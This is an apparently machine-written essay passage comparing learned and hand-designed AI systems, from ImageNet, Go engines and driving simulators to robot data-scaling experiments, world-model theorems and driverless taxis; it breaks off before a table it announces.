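The 2012 ImageNet contest is the best-known victory of learning over hand design, although both sides combined the two. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's neural network missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

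The runner-up started with hand-designed features. The most widely used at the time was SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT divides the area around a point into 16 squares and measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions in each square, which gives 128 numbers. Lowe chose these measurements because they change little when the object is larger, rotated or lit differently. The runner-up then used a learning method to find which combinations of features belonged to which category.

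Both teams therefore learned from labelled photographs, and the contest only compared learning all the stages with learning the last one. Krizhevsky's team also used extra photographs from a larger release of ImageNet, but these made little difference, as their error rate was 16.4% with only the contest's 1.2 million photographs. Nobody entered a system made entirely of hand-written rules. The categories included over a hundred breeds of dog, and even an expert would struggle to describe the difference between a Norfolk terrier and a Norwich terrier in terms of pixels.

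The network's first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour, much as hand-designed features did. People had apparently been good at designing this first step, but they couldn't write down how to get from edges to recognising a terrier. The winning network of 2015 had an error rate of 3.6%, compared with roughly 5% for a person who had practised the task. The contest ended in 2017.

### Games with and without the rules

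Board games should suit hand-written systems, because people invented the rules and can state them completely. But people find it hard to state how to tell a good position from a bad one. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to do this partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to explore promising sequences of moves, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would. The program plays a game against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates are closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. After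 three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

MuZero, from 2019, wasn't given the rules to plan with, so it learned a world model and searched inside that. One part of the model turns observations into an internal state, another predicts how a move will change that state, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The model was trained only to predict moves, rewards and results, so its internal state didn't have to contain the whole board. This partly answers the philosophers' frame problem, since no programmer had to decide what was relevant. MuZero played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi about as well as AlphaZero or better, though AlphaZero was given the rules. It also set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

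DeepMind's engineers still had to give MuZero a program that ran the games, listed the legal moves in the current position and determined who had won. MuZero could lose millions of games without causing any damage. Nobody has an equally accurate simulator of a kitchen, so MuZero's results show more about learning how a small environment works than about coping with a large one.

Even on a 19-by-19 board, playing millions of games doesn't prepare a program for every position. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned in a similar way to AlphaGo Zero. Their program won more than 97% of its games by tricking KataGo into misjudging large encircled groups of stones. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine used the same trick to win 14 games out of 15 against a top Go program that was, on average, far stronger than people. A hand-written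 program might have had other weaknesses.

In chess, the outcome was a program that combines learned and hand-written parts. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, whose position evaluation was hand-written, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and deleted the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2023. They kept the search procedure, which people had written and refined for decades. The resulting program is stronger than any human player.

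### A simple driving program that beat neural networks

Hand-written systems have won more recently than 1994. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues at the University of Tübingen won a contest on nuPlan, a simulator that replays traffic recorded in real cities. The contestants' programs received the positions of nearby vehicles and a detailed map, and had to steer the car for about 15 seconds at a time.

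The core of their program is a formula from 2000, the intelligent driver model, which determines how hard to accelerate behind another vehicle. If both cars are going at the same speed v, it can be written as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²].

Here a is the strongest comfortable acceleration, v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s is the gap to the car in front and s* is the driver's preferred gap. Suppose a is 1.5 m/s², the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and the driver would prefer a speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 17 metres. If the actual gap is 25 metres, the formula gives a gentle acceleration of about 0.5 m/s². If the gap is 10 metres, the car brakes at about 3.1 m/s².

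Dauner and colleagues ran this formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, giving 15 possible plans. Their program simulated each plan for four seconds, rated it for collisions, progress and comfort, and carried out the best one. The program scored 92 or 93 out of 100 for driving, depending on whether the other cars reacted to it. The formula on its own scored about 76.

The contest also scored how closely each program predicted the path that the human driver had taken. The hand-written program scored only 42 on prediction. A very simple neural network scored 86 on prediction but only about 50 on driving. For the contest, the team therefore used a network to adjust the later part of the predicted path, which hardly affected how the car drove. Many researchers had been using prediction scores to guide their development of learned planners, so part of the hand-written program's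 advantage was that its designers had focused on driving well.

That lead lasted about two years at most. In 2025, Bernhard Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues reported a network, trained by trial and error in simulation, that scored about 91 and ran much faster than earlier planners. The same year, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a network on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself. It used no recordings of human drivers and beat the previous best results on nuPlan and two other benchmarks.

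The hand-written program was also given a list of vehicles and their positions, already extracted from camera images. Hand-written systems do much worse at that extraction. The recorded situations were also mostly ordinary. When Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues added rarer ones in 2024, such as crash sites and pedestrians stepping into the road, neither hand-written nor learned planners could get through them safely.

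### Language models against classical planners

The planning programs that descend from early logical AI stayed ahead of learned systems for longer. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested language models on Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 found a correct plan for about 35% of 600 problems. When the researchers replaced the names of actions and conditions with unrelated words, keeping the logic the same, every language model they tried at first scored below 5%. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all of the renamed problems, because its method doesn't depend on what actions are called.

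In September 2024, the team tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of a set of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. It cost about $42 per 100 problems. Fast Downward took roughly a quarter of a second per problem on an ordinary computer.

By late 2025, language models had caught up with classical planners on standard problems. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave GPT-5 problems from a recent international planning competition, and it solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. It solved fewer when the names in the problems were disguised, though the drop was smaller than for earlier models. Models have improved a lot since then, so they may no longer have this weakness.

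The same three researchers also combined the approaches. They had language models write small Python programs, like those a person might write by hand, to estimate how far a state is from the goal. They then used the best of these programs to guide an ordinary search. On problems the models hadn't seen, the search solved more with these programs than with the standard estimates that people had spent decades developing. A planner that works this way still checks every step by explicit rules, so any plan it returns is correct if the problem is described correctly.

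### Scores, costs and fixed tasks

These tests seldom give both sides the same resources. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games, far more than Stockfish's volunteer developers had. SPANAM had been in daily use for years when it beat Pangloss. Learned systems also differ widely in how much computation they need, and *Hy-MT3* reports that Tencent's model outperformed some that needed over 30 times as much to run. A result can therefore show that one system was better without showing that its method makes better use of money or computing power. If a business only plans a few thousand similar deliveries a day, a classical planner may well be the sensible choice, even if a language model could also do the job.

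The tests also fix the task and the scoring in advance. The organisers of a translation contest decide what counts as a passage, and the nuPlan organisers defined driving as choosing a path when the positions of all nearby cars are known. A household robot, by contrast, would have to notice that the rice has gone mouldy without being asked, and people in the same household may disagree about whether it did a good job. A contest between two systems on a predefined task can't show how well either would work out what the task is.

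### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the two researchers behind the big world hypothesis, generalised from such cases in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that in the long run, general methods that can use more computing power beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the task. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own understanding into their systems, which helped at first and was satisfying. Progress then levelled off, and methods based on search or learning overtook these systems as computing became cheaper.

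Sutton agrees with Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus that the world is too complex to write down by hand. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe objects, space or other agents. He argued that they should build in only the methods that let a system discover these things itself.

The later cases mostly follow Sutton's pattern. In translation, Candide lost in 1994, and learned systems took over between 2007 and 2016. In driving simulation and planning, learned systems caught up within about two or three years. But Sutton set no deadline, so a hand-written system that is currently ahead never counts against his claim. He also chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out. Nobody has drawn up a full list of tasks and checked how often learning won. Such a list would include many tasks, such as adding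 numbers or running a dishwasher, where a hand-written program is so obviously adequate that nobody tests a learned one against it.

Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in the essay "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that convolutional networks, the type that won ImageNet, succeed because people built in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. People also designed the rest of the network's architecture and collected and labelled the photographs. Brooks concluded that human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work. He added that using ever more computing is expensive, takes a lot of energy, and depends on chips continuing to improve.

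Brooks is right that people still contributed a great deal, but this doesn't refute the essay, because the contributions he lists are far smaller than the knowledge they replaced. The assumption about moving objects is a single design decision that applies to all 1,000 categories, whereas hand-written rules would have to deal with each breed of dog. His point about labels is stronger, because a million labelled photographs contain a great deal of human knowledge, even if nobody wrote it down as rules.

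The same question arises for language models, which learn from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they are a good example of his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also build in human knowledge, and the supply of text is limited. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another case of researchers relying too much on human knowledge.

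AlphaGo Zero supports that forecast for games, since dropping human examples made it stronger than its predecessor. But it could play 4.9 million games in three days. A robot that cleared up after three meals a day would need about 4,500 years to make as many attempts, so it would have to learn from far fewer, share experience with many other robots, or start from what people have already written and recorded.

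## How learned systems do as the number of environments grows

A household robot can't practise in every kitchen. If the world is too complex to learn, the robot should need an unmanageable number of training kitchens before it can cope with unfamiliar ones. Researchers can test this by training robots in different numbers of environments and measuring how well they do in new ones.

### From one environment to 32

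In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how a robot arm's performance changes with the number of environments it learns from. One task was to pick up a bottle, tip it over a mug and put it down on a coaster. The other was to pick up a computer mouse and place it on a mouse pad, facing forwards. People used a hand-held gripper with a camera to record about 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 environments, with a different set of objects in every environment. The team trained separate networks to imitate demonstrations from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments.

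Each network made 40 attempts with new objects in eight new environments. The networks took turns in random order, and human testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task. The networks trained in all 32 environments succeeded in 85% of attempts at pouring and 92.5% of attempts with the mouse. The team then tried two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, with success rates of 87.5% and 90%. Four people had collected all the data for these two tasks in one afternoon.

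The variety of environments mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. A network that learned the mouse task from about 220 demonstrations in two environments scored 15% of the available points in new environments. With about 220 demonstrations spread over all 32 environments, the score was 70%. In another experiment, with 16 environments, results stopped improving after about 800 demonstrations, although the team had recorded more than 6,400.

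The robot also didn't need to see every combination of environment and object. The team used only 32 of the 1,024 possible pairs of 32 environments and 32 objects. Haug and colleagues would count all 1,024 as separate contingencies, but the networks evidently learned enough about places and about objects to handle new pairs.

But the networks' vision component had already learned from a large collection of images. When the team trained the same component from scratch, the score for pouring fell from 90% to 3%. So 32 environments were enough for a network that had already learned a lot about what the world looks like.

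### How many environments it takes to halve the errors

Lin and colleagues published their raw scores, so anyone can estimate the cost of further improvement. The table shows the results for the mouse task with new environments and new objects. The last column comes from fitting a power law to the six results, which gives

share of points missed ≈ 1.26 × n^(−0.68),

where n is the number of training environments.

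| Training environments | Points scored | Points missed | Points missed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 126% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 85.4% | 79% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 61.3% | 49% |
| 8 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 31% |
| 16 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 19% |
| 32 | 92.1% | 7.9% | 12% |

By this formula, halving the share of missed points takes 2^(1/0.68), or about 2.8, times as many environments, so 32 environments would have to become about 90. The factor for pouring is 3.3. In experiments where the environment changed but the object stayed the same, the factor was 2.3 for pouring and 4.4 for the mouse.

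This growth isn't explosive, but it still requires a lot of work. Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 99% on the mouse task would take 1,191 environments, each with its own objects. At 32 environments an afternoon, four people would need about 37 afternoons. A score of 99.9% would take about 35,000 environments, or nearly 1,100 afternoons, for a single task.

The formula is only a rough guide, even within the range of the data. For one environment, it predicts that the robot will miss more points than are available. It also underestimates the improvement from 16 environments to 32, which removed 62% of the missed points instead of the predicted 38%. With so few attempts, chance also affects the results, and 37 successes out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate between about 80% and 98%.

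The improvement could stop beyond 32 environments. If the gripper is the wrong shape for one mouse in 20, the robot will keep dropping that mouse however many rooms it trains in. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may be irreducible, but their six results were too few to estimate how many. It seems reasonable to use the formula for 64 or perhaps 128 environments, but the forecast for 1,191 is speculative and the figure of 35,000 is only an illustration.

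Later work supports the rough size of the exponent but not the exact formula. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) reports on 76 networks that learned two tasks with different numbers of training objects. Each made 480 attempts with unfamiliar objects. The exponents were 0.76 and 0.72, so halving the shortfall took about 2.5 times as many objects. But the results curved away from a pure power law as scores approached their maximum.

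*RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a similar problem with predicting how learned world models for robots improve with more computing power. A formula whose exponent changed as computing power increased predicted results outside the fitted data two to three times as accurately as one with a fixed exponent.

### Whole rooms in unfamiliar homes

Placing a mouse on a pad takes a few seconds, whereas clearing up a room takes minutes and involves many different movements. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot could clear up rooms in homes it had never entered. They work at Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots. Their model controls a wheeled robot with two arms. When somebody tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the model first produces a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements for that step.

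The team collected about 400 hours of data from robots of this type in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot, laboratory recordings, and pictures and captions from the web. In three real homes outside the training data, the robot consistently put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and other items in a drawer. The scoring gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes counted as about 50%.

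To measure the effect of variety, the team trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of examples each time. They tested each version in mock homes on four tasks, including making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as a model trained on data from the mock homes.

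This comparison is more informative than a success rate alone because it separates failures caused by an unfamiliar home from failures with other causes. After training on about a hundred homes, the robot did nearly as well on these tasks in a new home as in one it knew. Most of its remaining mistakes must therefore have had causes that would also affect a robot that knew the home. For example, it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly, and its arm could hide the spill it was supposed to wipe. Unfamiliarity still mattered in some cases, since unusual drawer handles caused persistent trouble.

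Data from the 104 locations alone was not enough. When Black and colleagues left out the data from other sources, performance was much worse, even for a model that trained in the test homes. They consider it infeasible to collect enough robot data to cover every plausible household situation. In their experiments, a robot could learn part of what it needed from situations that other machines or people had already recorded.

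Figure, a humanoid robot company, tested this more directly in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes how its robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes near San Francisco where the company had collected no data. Figure trained two models on the same demonstrations of these tasks, recorded elsewhere. One had first learned from many recordings of human behaviour, and the other started with random parameters. The first completed 56% of its attempts and the second 9%.

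The robot passed only if it completed the whole task without anyone stepping in for safety. In the living room it had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket. A robot that succeeds with each toy 96% of the time, independently of the others, will collect all 14 toys in about 56% of attempts. This scoring therefore makes a robot look much worse on long tasks than on short ones, and Figure's percentage isn't comparable with Physical Intelligence's scores.

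Figure's data are also cheaper to collect than robot demonstrations. Alexander Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* puts the result at 237 successes in 420 attempts and reports that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, equivalent to 2,100 people filming around the clock. The experiment shows that a robot can get some of the variety it needs from human activity, but it doesn't show how many different homes those people would have to film in.

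### Which kinds of variety transfer

Several experiments from late 2026 suggest that adding environments helps, but only with the things that differ between them. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) tested far more than 32 environments, though in simulation. The researchers kept the number of cup-stacking demonstrations at 1,000 and increased the number of training worlds from 10 to 1,000. Performance in 100 unfamiliar scenes kept improving.

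In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), extra training in up to 16 scenes with the same object raised a robot's success rate in new scenes by as much as 36.5 percentage points. This training made the robot worse at handling new objects, but with one of the two training methods, its performance on them recovered as the number of scenes grew. That method also began to help with new objects once the training covered eight different objects.

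People therefore have to identify the important kinds of variety and include them in the training data. This is much less work than covering every combination, but overlooking one of them is a serious problem. For example, a robot trained in a thousand kitchens with dry floors may still slip on a wet floor.

The robot's own body can vary too. *OmniAct* (2026) reports that training on more simulated robot bodies improved performance on bodies the model hadn't controlled before. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, folded T-shirts with an industrial robot in 80% of attempts, although nobody had recorded any folding with that robot. Experienced remote operators did about as well when they first tried the task with that robot.

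Demonstrations in more rooms won't necessarily make a robot more precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats the range of situations a robot can handle as largely separate from the precision of its movements. For example, a robot may recognise a thousand different keyholes and still miss each one by two millimetres.

### One system in many games

Games offer many more environments than a robotics laboratory can build. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm called DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks without adjusting its settings for any of them. DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own experience and practises on the model's predictions. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, which takes a long series of steps, such as making a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone for a better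 one.

DreamerV3's results are strong evidence that engineers don't need a new learning method for each environment, but it still had to learn each kind of task separately. A copy that had learned Minecraft couldn't play an Atari game without further training. Hafner and colleagues present a single world model for many domains as a goal for future research.

SIMA 2 (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind system built on a Gemini language model, comes closer to that goal. Like a person, it looks at the screen and follows instructions using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It could carry out instructions in games that weren't in its training data, including the Viking survival game ASKA, but it had a short memory and struggled with very long tasks.

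General-purpose language models have since gone further without special training for a particular game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). The game stayed paused while the model worked out each move, and the model's training data probably included walkthroughs of such a well-known game.

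GPT-6 Astra also got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes how a monster then blew up the chest holding the model's best equipment, and the model did little but grow potatoes for several hours. Minecraft generates a new landscape for each game, so the model got this far without having memorised the map, but it failed to recover from losing its equipment.

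ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of games in which prior knowledge doesn't help much. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of available actions, but isn't told what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Each game has several levels, and later ones add new rules to those the player has already worked out.

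According to *VISTA* (2026), a system gets full credit for a level if it uses as many actions as people do when they first play it, less if it uses more, and none if it doesn't finish. The score measures how quickly a system learns a new environment, while a robot's success rate in new homes mostly measures how much it learned beforehand.

However, a low score can have several causes. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that follow the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. People use fewer actions than AI models in the original games, but the researchers didn't find this advantage in the text versions. This suggests part of the difficulty is interpreting pictures and spatial relations rather than working out unfamiliar rules, though five inexact copies are weak evidence.

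The score also depends on the software that manages a model's memory and tools, and the benchmark doesn't specify that software. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that the games are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test designed around the weaknesses of AI shows where they are, but it isn't a fair sample of the new environments a system would encounter in ordinary work.

### Why general competence requires a world model

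DreamerV3 learns an explicit world model, whereas π0.5 mostly learns which movements to make. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that can achieve enough different long-term goals has learned a description of its environment, even if nobody designed it to. Brooks wanted his robots to avoid describing the world, but such an agent cannot, even if it mostly learns movements as π0.5 does.

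The theorem covers an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives goals of up to n steps. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 50% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

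The proof shows how to extract the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a drawer jams in 20% of a robot's attempts to close it. Somebody tells the robot to try to close the drawer 100 times and to commit to either at most k jams or more than k. If k is 5, a competent robot will choose "more than 5", and if k is 40, it will choose "at most 40". Its choice switches when k is somewhere near 20, which reveals roughly how often the drawer jams. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete world model.

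If the true probability of an outcome is P, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the drawer, P is 0.2. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 6 percentage points when n is 101 and about 0.6 points when n is 10,001. So an agent that handles longer goals must have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals needs no such model. For example, a reflex can be enough to stop an arm when a toddler touches it, but not to plan a dinner.

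In tests of the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the extracted models were accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can see only in part, such as a robot's surroundings when the cupboard doors are shut.

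Learning spares people from writing a description of the world, but a general agent still has to contain one. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Someone who agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody can obtain such a model could use the theorem as an argument against general AI.

That argument would need a stricter standard than useful work requires. The theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same environment, so the agent doesn't have to predict what is inherently unpredictable. The agent can also know little about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, the permitted error for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 15 times that probability, so an agent can satisfy the conditions without learning that the outcome ever happens. *An Introduction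 to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise treats a world model as capturing the properties relevant to its purpose, rather than every detail.

The gaps are a problem for safety because accidents are rare. The theorem is also limited to new goals in one environment, whereas the robotics experiments test similar goals in new environments. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge, because the agent also has to know what causes what.

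### Why robots are behind software

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* describes it in terms of computation, saying that basic movement requires much more than high-level reasoning. Moravec argued that people underestimate how hard seeing and moving are because these skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought has had very little time to evolve.

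The pattern was still visible in November 2026, when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid while separate software kept it balanced, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Each model had five practice runs for each of ten tasks and was then tested in scenes with different layouts and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the task in 61 of 100 attempts.

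All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. In a separate test, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The models mostly failed at grasping and had no trouble with the new layouts, so the variety of environments was not the main obstacle here.

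Part of the difficulty is how the model connects to the robot. Laurente-Ticong also describes a test by another group, Robocurve, in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With better control software but the same model, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team similarly found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot.

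Speed matters too. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra has to pause for seconds between movements. A model can take that long to work out its next move in Portal, but not when it has to catch a falling glass.

Robots move better when they run models trained specifically for robots. Google DeepMind announced one such model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10, 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid running it took metal brackets out of crates and arranged them in trays on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind also tested the model on over 200 laboratory tasks, such as tying a bow, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than earlier versions achieved.

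UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that DeepMind's researchers think the remaining 4% will be hard to remove, and that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular scenarios and the ability to do many things. If that trade-off persists, it would be a real drawback of generality, though a much milder one than an exponential explosion.

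Moravec's paradox may partly reflect a shortage of data. The internet contains a lot of text but very few recordings of what hands feel as they handle objects. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of dexterity challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could learn from demonstrations. He had expected putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. According to the article's title, robots beat his test within months. His mistake is a reason not to treat today's gap between software and robots as permanent.

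### Outside the laboratory

Experimenters remove some of the world's variety from their tests, often for good reasons. Lin and colleagues kept the cap on the bottle in their pouring tests, so nothing could spill. In Figure's tests, staff placed the toys in advance. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a household product would also have to work safely around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

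Developers regularly discover kinds of variety they hadn't thought of. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a walking robot that coped with almost every surface until it met one thick, high-friction carpet. The company responded by buying a lot of carpets. Another company's warehouse simulation assumed that people would always walk to the nearest robot, and when real people didn't, its software worked much worse. A third company's robots sometimes shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position, which training in more rooms would not have fixed.

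The choice of tasks can also determine which model ranks first. RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, briefly ranked Astra above specialised robot models. Astra did well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but poorly on those that required precise movements. Another model might have ranked first if the benchmark had included a few more tasks that required precise movements.

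It is also hard to establish that a test task is new to the system. With step-by-step coaching, π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which Physical Intelligence presented as a new combination of known skills. But The Decoder found that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. The company concedes that, with so much training data, nobody can be certain which tasks are new.

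Companies' arrangements suggest that they don't yet rely on robots to handle every new setting unaided. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced access to the company's latest models through a service built around customers uploading their own data to adapt a model to their application. Buyers of the home robot NEO can have a person supervise it remotely during unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Robots may come to need less of this help, particularly if they learn from their own work. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws mostly leave out this kind of learning, since they describe how robots improve before they are deployed.

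Laboratory tests are also too short to measure rare failures. If a household uses 50 dishes a day and its robot breaks one in 1,000, the robot will break a dish about every 20 days. To be 95% confident that the breakage rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would have to watch the robot handle about 3,000 dishes without breaking any. Lin and colleagues gave each network 40 attempts, and Figure's better model had 420.

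## Driverless cars on public roads

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a learned system operating in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, enough to measure failures far too rare to show up in a few hundred laboratory attempts. City streets are also an open environment, since other people drive, walk and cycle on them, dig them up and sometimes close them without notice.

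### From many small programs to a few large models

Engineers have traditionally divided driving into four jobs. Mapping records the lanes and traffic lights in advance. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses the car's own path and speed. The programs in the nuPlan contest received the list of objects, but a car on the road has to produce it from its own sensor readings.

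Driverless cars first used learning for perception, while people wrote much of the planning by hand. Separate learned programs found pedestrians, tracked cars and read traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. Digital had a similar problem maintaining XCON's rules.

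Prediction methods then became more like those of language models. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes a 2023 Waymo model that treats the paths of road users as sentences whose words are small movements. It predicts the next movement of several road users together, so one driver's braking can change the prediction for the next driver. The model performed better when it was larger and had more data.

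Waymo (2024) described a single "foundation model" for driving as an opportunity, and by the end of 2025 the company had one. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three parts of the model. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The second, which is slower and was trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, it can prompt the car to take another route even when the lane beside the fire is clear. The third uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Waymo trains the parts together, so a bad path can lead to corrections in perception as well as planning. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it.

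Waymo still constrains this model in two ways. It supplies a detailed map, which the car treats as one more source of information because the road may have changed. A separate program also checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. That program uses learned methods too, so it isn't purely rule-based. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, defends the extra check by arguing that even the best AI models hallucinate and a car can't undo a mistake by trying again.

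Tesla relies more on learning. According to the release notes for version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in 2024, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Tesla's cars use cameras but not lidar. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because different kinds of sensor can contradict each other, but Waymo opened its freeway service three months later.

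Tesla also limits its cars with rules, but these mainly restrict where the cars can go. Before its taxi service started in Austin in June 2025, Musk said the cars would stay in the safest parts of the city and avoid any intersection they might not handle well. At first, an employee sat in each car to supervise.

Crash statistics can't yet show which design is safer. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that companies have to disclose crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

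### Where the cars may drive

Both companies rely on an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a car may drive itself. It can specify areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. A car that needs no human supervision within such limits is at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions, but IIHS notes that none exists.

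The domain limits the number of environments much as a dishwasher's steel box does, although Waymo doesn't build the roads. It also lets a company start with easier places and add harder ones later. The table combines dates from IIHS, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and Waymo's filings with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

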